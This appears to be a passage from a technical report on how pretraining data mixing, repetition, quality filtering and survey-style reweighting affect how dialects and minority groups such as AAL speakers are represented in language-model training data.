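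How often a model can usefully reread a text depends on what else it reads. When developers repeat a whole dataset, *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) found meaningful gains up to about 16 passes and very little after that. Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, studied scarce text inside a large mixture, which is closer to the case of a minority group. In over 2,000 training runs, they mixed small amounts of German, Swahili, mathematics and other text with plentiful English web text. The best number of passes reached 15 to 20. They model the value of *r* passes through *T* unique tokens as

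*T* × (1 + *r*₁(1 − exp(−(*r* − 1)/*r*₁))),

where a larger *r*₁ means that repeated text keeps its value for longer. With an illustrative *r*₁ of 15, the 31 passes would be worth about 14 passes' worth of new text. The formula leaves out overfitting, which in their experiments eventually made predictions of new German text worse.

Other results suggest that the limit on repetition is lower. In *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2026) found that about five passes were best for mathematics and fewer for Wikipedia, code and medical text. The two studies may disagree because scarce text made up different shares of their training budgets. In Li and colleagues' experiments, it made up at least 2.5 percent of the budget before any repetition, so 20 passes would have filled at least half the budget. In one of Sedova's runs, it made up about 0.1 percent.

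Li and colleagues also found that the harder a kind of text was to predict, the fewer times it could usefully be repeated (a correlation of −0.94). Elle's models predicted AAL less well than mainstream English, so AAL might be usefully repeated fewer times than most text. But the correlation comes from only four kinds of text, none of them a dialect.

A looser filter is probably better than heavy repetition. Sedova and colleagues used DCLM's classifier to select scarce high-quality text at several cutoffs. After 30 billion training tokens, the best model using the top 10 percent had a loss of 2.33 on the classifier's positive examples, compared with 2.80 for the top 1 percent, which was repeated much more often. If admitting lower-scoring documents helps even by the filter's own standard, a developer who wants more AAL should first look at the AAL documents the filter rejected.

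### What mixture methods optimize

Developers usually set weights for whole sources, such as code, Wikipedia or a language, rather than for single documents. Chen, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining*, describe the usual goal as finding the shares *k* that minimize

*L*(*θ*(*k*)),

where *θ*(*k*) is the model trained on that mixture and *L* is its loss on held-out text. This goal promotes representation only if the held-out text is itself representative.

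Multilingual models often use a simpler rule called temperature sampling, which raises each source's share to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to add up to 1. Google's mT5 used a *T* of 3.33 and its multilingual BERT used 1.43. If the invented group were a separate source, mT5's value would raise its share from 2.7 to about 25 percent, and multilingual BERT's would raise it to about 7.5 percent. Restoring its original 10 percent would require a *T* of about 1.63. The rule gives small sources more weight, but that weight isn't based on any group's share of a population.

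DSIR, a 2023 method that shaped much of the later work, estimates how much more common a document's words and word pairs are in a chosen target corpus than in raw web text, then samples documents according to that ratio. *Post-stratified importance sampling* (2026) points out that this importance weighting is equivalent to the inverse-probability weighting that pollsters use. DSIR could therefore correct a skew if its target were a representative sample of writing, but with Wikipedia and books as the target, it reproduces the skew of those sources.

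DoReMi has an aim that sounds closer to fairness. It trains a small reference model, then trains a second small model while giving more weight to the sources on which that model lags furthest behind the reference:

min over *θ*, max over *w*, of Σ *w*(*k*) × [*L*ₖ(*θ*) − *L*ₖ(reference)].

But the method can protect a group only if the group's text is a separate source. Even then, the extra weight depends on the gap between the two models' losses, not on how high those losses are. If both models have a loss of 3.6 on a dialect and losses of 2.5 and 2.3 on Wikipedia, Wikipedia gets extra weight and the dialect gets none, even though both models do worse on the dialect.

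| Method | How it sets shares | What it aims for |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature sampling | Flattens the existing shares | More text from small sources |
| UniMax | Equal shares, with a limit on repetition | Balance between sources |
| DSIR | Samples text that resembles a target corpus | Similarity to that corpus |
| DoReMi | Favors sources where a small model lags behind a reference | A small worst-case gap |
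| DoGE | Favors sources whose training updates also help the target text | Low loss on the target text |
| RegMix | Predicts results from many small training runs | Low loss on held-out text |
| Post-stratification | Uses known population shares | A match with the population |

DoGE compares gradients, and in Elle's tests the gradients of AAL and mainstream English were unusually dissimilar, so DoGE might give AAL little weight when the target text is mainstream. But *XDoGE* (Lacunza, Gonzalez-Agirre and colleagues, 2025), a multilingual version, shows that the outcome can be hard to predict. It weighted text in English, Spanish, Portuguese, Catalan, Galician and Basque. Without a minimum, some weights fell almost to zero early in training and could not recover, because the model no longer saw enough of the language, while Basque, which is unrelated to the other five, could gain more and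 more weight. The researchers solved this by guaranteeing every source a weight of at least 2 percent.

Guaranteeing a language a share of the training data can require extreme repetition. Some of the team's models trained on the Galician text up to 450 times. The team reported gains over equal weights in many languages, but switched to training existing models further, partly to avoid so much repetition.

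The newest methods mostly improve the search for a good data mixture and leave its goal unchanged. *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* (2026) addresses the large swings in DoReMi's weights during training, but still aims for good performance on validation text. *Domain Mixture Design via Log-Likelihood Differences for Aligning Language Models* (2026) chooses weights that move a model towards a specified target model. This could in principle improve representation, but someone would first have to build a representative model to use as the target.

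Small trials can also be misleading about scarce text. *Repetition Mismatch* (2026) explains that the same mixture requires more repetition in a longer training run. If a dialect has 100 million tokens of text and makes up 1 percent of the mixture, a trial on 10 billion tokens goes through that text once, while a run on a trillion tokens goes through it 100 times.

### Separate thresholds and filters

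A developer can avoid much of this repetition by using a different cutoff for each group. Suppose quality scores follow a bell curve in two groups and group B's average is half a standard deviation lower. A cutoff that keeps 10 percent of group A's documents keeps only 3.7 percent of group B's. Lowering B's cutoff by half a standard deviation keeps 10 percent of both, and every additional document is new to the model. But if the lower scores reflect more spam, the lower cutoff also lets in more spam. Olmo 3's developers already grade documents within each topic, and the same system could in principle work for regions.

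Different cutoffs are already in use for language identification. For each language, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025), in *FineWeb2*, set the minimum confidence score to

max(0.3, min(0.9, median − standard deviation)),

calculated from the scores of documents that the detector assigns to that language. The best thresholds for Arabic and Russian were above 0.8. For Swahili the best was about 0.3, and even that removed nearly 65 percent of the documents labeled Swahili. Under the single threshold of 0.7 used for an earlier corpus, mC4, the loss would be greater. The team chose the formula because it came close to the thresholds that gave the best benchmark results in nine languages, so any gain in representation is a side effect.

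Another step in the FineWeb2 pipeline could work against small communities. After removing duplicates, the pipeline repeats some of the remaining documents based on their quality and how many copies the web contained. *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (2025) supports this idea, finding that heavily duplicated documents in one corpus were likely to be of higher quality. But a family's blog post usually exists in only one place, so this step would not give it more weight.

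Developers who build a filter for one language can adapt the standard of quality, but they often import the American one. In *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering*, Negoiță, Masala and Rebedea (2025) kept FineWeb-Edu's educational scale. They used 100 hand-labeled texts, half of them translated from English, to choose a language model, which then rated over a million Romanian pages. Training on the highest-rated pages improved scores on Romanian translations of three English-language benchmarks.

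The Romanian filter used the same scale as the English one but shifted the mix of topics differently. Food and dining made up a similar share of the unfiltered text in both languages, but filtering raised that share in Romanian and lowered it in English.

Results from the German filters that Aynetdinov and colleagues built suggest that a standard less tied to school lessons lowers benchmark scores only slightly. They noticed that some pages with low educational scores contained useful information without teaching anything, so they also trained a filter for information value. It kept 8.8 percent of documents, compared with 6.1 percent for the educational filter. Models trained on the information-value selection averaged 38.0 percent on benchmarks, compared with 38.6 percent for the educational selection. The team did not examine whose writing the additional pages contained.

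Rules that use location can exclude people who live outside their language's home country. *Marco-MoE* describes a pipeline that keeps highly rated documents if their predicted country fits their language. It could reject documents written by a Spanish-speaking family in Texas if the United States doesn't count as a fit for Spanish.

Some developers set quotas directly. *Phoenix-VL 1.5 Medium Technical Report* (2026) describes a model for Singapore whose developers increased the share of Southeast Asian and neighboring languages while still using quality classifiers to choose the text. *Saudi-Dialect-ALLaM* (2025) describes a model fine-tuned on equal amounts of two Saudi dialects, Hijazi and Najdi, each marked with a tag. The researchers dropped every example whose dialect was unclear, which makes the quota exact but may exclude the writing of people who mix the two.

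### Tests of survey-style correction

Eckman and colleagues ran the closest test of weighting in AI training, a simulation that used labels rather than web text. When one half of the population had supplied two-thirds of the labels, post-stratification weighted that half's labels by 0.5/0.667 = 0.75 and the other half's by 0.5/0.333 = 1.5. Because the second weight is twice the first, copying each of the scarcer labels once was enough to correct the model's probabilities for offensive language.

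The conditions were ideal for weighting because the simulation recorded which half each person belonged to, the population shares were exact, no other trait affected the labels, and the correction needed only one extra copy. The researchers drew only one version of each dataset, so chance may have affected the results. They caution that weights on real data reduce bias only if the traits used for weighting are related to the labels.

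Any benefit from training with weights might not show up in ordinary tests. *Survey-aware Machine Learning* (2026), a guideline for health research, compared models trained with and without survey weights. The models performed about equally when every test case counted the same. When the researchers weighted the test cases to match the population, the model trained with weights scored higher, though the difference could have been due to chance. The guideline recommends weighting the evaluation if researchers can weight only the training or the evaluation. For language models, this would mean weighting benchmark results by group before trying to reweight trillions of training tokens.

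Even an easy correction can depend heavily on the choice of target. Song and Hong (2026), in *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data*, examined a million synthetic Korean personas that Nvidia released for use in AI prompts. They compared the personas' sex, age group and province with official statistics. They measured the gap as half the sum of the absolute differences in share across 204 combinations of these traits, which equals the largest error in the share of any group built from those combinations.

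| Reference population | Before adjustment (points) | After raking (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Resident register, April 2026 | 1.81 | 0.73 |
| Resident register, January 2025 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| 2024 census, Korean nationals only | 0.56 | 0.54 |

The register shifted by 1.60 points between January 2025 and April 2026, more than twice the difference between the personas and the January version. Post-stratification eliminated the remaining difference, as it always does when no combination is empty. The weights were mild, ranging from 0.87 to 1.24 for the April 2026 register.

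This case was unusually favorable because every persona came with its traits and South Korea keeps detailed population records. No such records exist for how much people write in each dialect or which views they would express online. Matching the population's ages and provinces also doesn't make the personas' opinions realistic. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) gave synthetic survey respondents the weights of the real people they imitated. This barely changed the share of variation in Gemini's answers that the persona traits could predict, which went from 0.695 to 0.692. The share for humans was under 0.2. The paper adds that using such weights assumes models and humans have the same errors of representation.

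### What weights cannot restore

Weighting cannot restore a group with no documents, because any multiple of zero is zero. Survey statisticians have a partial solution called multilevel regression and post-stratification. They fit a model that predicts answers from people's traits, use it to estimate an average for every combination of traits, and weight those averages by population. *Bayesian hierarchical weighting adjustment and survey inference* (Si, Trangucci and colleagues, 2017) uses this method for a New York survey with 2,002 respondents and 48,000 possible combinations. Where a combination has few respondents, the model relies more on data from similar people, which also prevents extreme weights. *Hierarchical Gaussian Processes for Survey Weighting* (2026) likewise predicts results for combinations with no respondents.

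These methods work well for measuring a corpus. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) used a version of them to estimate how much of Common Crawl is AI-generated. The researchers modeled the rate in each category of page from a sample, then weighted the categories by their number of pages. This calculation produces a number, but a language model needs text to learn from. Text in a related dialect may help the model with grammar, but can't supply what the missing people would have written. A developer could generate synthetic text instead, but it would reflect the generating model's idea of those people.

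A group's surviving documents may also be unlike those that the filter removed. After post-stratification, the remaining error in an average is

Σ *P*(*g*) × (average among *g*'s surviving texts − average among all of *g*'s texts).

Suppose 60 percent of the invented group's texts express some opinion, but only 40 percent of those that survive filtering do, perhaps because people who hold the opinion write less formally. Among everyone else's texts, the figure is 30 percent before and after filtering. The opinion then appears in 33 percent of the original pool and 30.3 percent of the filtered corpus. Weighting raises the filtered figure to 31 percent, which closes only about a quarter of the gap.

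Giving a group's text more weight can exaggerate whatever is unusual about the sample that survived filtering. If most of the surviving texts are song lyrics, a model trained on them with a weight of 31 will still learn little about how the group's members write to their relatives. Before raising the weight, a developer could have members of the group read a random sample of the surviving text and compare it with what the filter rejected.

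This assumes that the developer knows which documents belong to the group. Weighting also repeats any text that the detector mislabels. If FineWeb-Edu's AAL labels were as unreliable as those the annotators checked in C4, only about a fifth of the repeated text would be AAL that sounded native.

More accurate labels would create a privacy problem. A database that links web pages to their authors' ethnicity, religion or sexuality could expose people who never agreed to be listed, and European data protection law gives such information special protection. Eckman and colleagues warn that even releasing weights calculated from labelers' traits may raise confidentiality concerns.

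Facebook's survey offers a possible model. The universities collected the answers and sent Facebook only respondents' random ID numbers. Facebook then calculated the weights from its own data without seeing any answers, and the weights went only to approved researchers. For training data, an independent body could hold texts from volunteers who had described themselves, run developers' filters on the texts, and publish only totals for each group. This would be enough to measure a skew, but weighting a whole corpus would still require labels for billions of documents.

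Someone must also choose the target shares. If the target for AAL were 10 percent, the estimated share of Americans who speak it, instead of its share of FineWeb, each document would have to appear over 11,000 times instead of 31. DoReMi's worst-case approach doesn't require population shares, but someone still has to decide which groups count as separate sources, and that decision largely determines the result.

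### New text and later training

When little text survives filtering, collecting more is better than repeating what remains. A billion tokens, or roughly 750 million words, is only 0.1% of a trillion-token corpus, but 3,000 writers each producing 1,000 words a day would need 250 working days to write that much. Commissioned writing is therefore much more practical for tests and post-training, which need far less text.

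Existing text is cheaper, but careful selection can discard most of it. *5-Dialects-BN* (2026) collected about 24,000 short texts in five regional dialects of Bangla and kept 6,000. The first filter removed texts that a language detector could not identify as Bangla with at least 85 percent confidence, which may have excluded some of the strongest dialect. Native speakers then checked that each remaining text had at least one feature typical of the dialect and did not mix in much English. These checks keep out standard Bangla, but they also remove some of the ordinary ways dialect speakers write.

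The team left out private groups and pages behind a login. People probably use dialect most freely there, but they haven't offered those conversations to the public. A community that builds its own corpus could ask members to donate such writing, describe their own dialect and agree on how developers may use it. This would solve the labeling problem and respect authors' wishes. The donors would still be volunteers, so the corpus could overrepresent the people most interested in the project. Common Crawl has asked people to suggest websites, which takes less effort and can reach more text, but those sites still have to pass developers' filters.

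A model's expressed views are easiest to change in post-training, because consistent rewards can outweigh a moderate skew from pretraining. Post-training is less suited to supplying missing knowledge. *The Culture Funnel* (2026) reports that a model fine-tuned on cultural data still scored from 0.20 to 0.67, depending on the country, on one set of prompts from a test of everyday cultural knowledge.

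Fine-tuning also requires deciding how much weight to give each population. *Aligned but Flattened* (2026), which studies a trade-off between matching cultures and preserving diversity, trained models on 24,324 examples from 14 countries, including 1,842 from the United States and 1,674 from Cyprus. This treats countries almost equally, but gives each Cypriot over a hundred times the weight of each American.

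*Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) trains reward models on culturally balanced preferences and acknowledges similar limits. It treats each country as one culture and uses only English-language data, so its results may not hold for people in Chile or Mexico who normally use Spanish.

### Publishing retention rates

Developers could publish how much of each group's text every filtering step removes. This would show which step causes a loss and whether a looser cutoff would help, though it wouldn't correct the skew by itself. Measuring these losses also takes far fewer labels than weighting does. If a filter keeps 5 percent of a group's documents, a random sample of 1,900 documents by different authors would estimate that rate with a standard error of half a percentage point. *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (2026) found too much American English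 in both pretraining and post-training data, and recommends tracking regional varieties of English at both stages.

Outsiders can do some of this work if developers release their data from before filtering. Penedo and colleagues published a version of FineWeb2 from after deduplication but before the quality rules, so anyone can compare it with the filtered version for a particular language or region. The comparison doesn't reveal what language identification had already removed.

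*DiaLLM* (2026), which trains models on varieties of English from an existing research collection, shows what such a report might look like. Its cleaning process kept all of the British and Nigerian text, 63.5 percent of the American, 41.5 percent of the Indian and 37.1 percent of the Hong Kong text. The paper attributes the differences to formatting, transcription quality and completeness, so they are little evidence of how people in those places write. Hong Kong had the lowest retention rate but still had the most text after cleaning, 1.9 million tokens. Readers would therefore need to know how much text there was before and after each step, as well as the retention rate.
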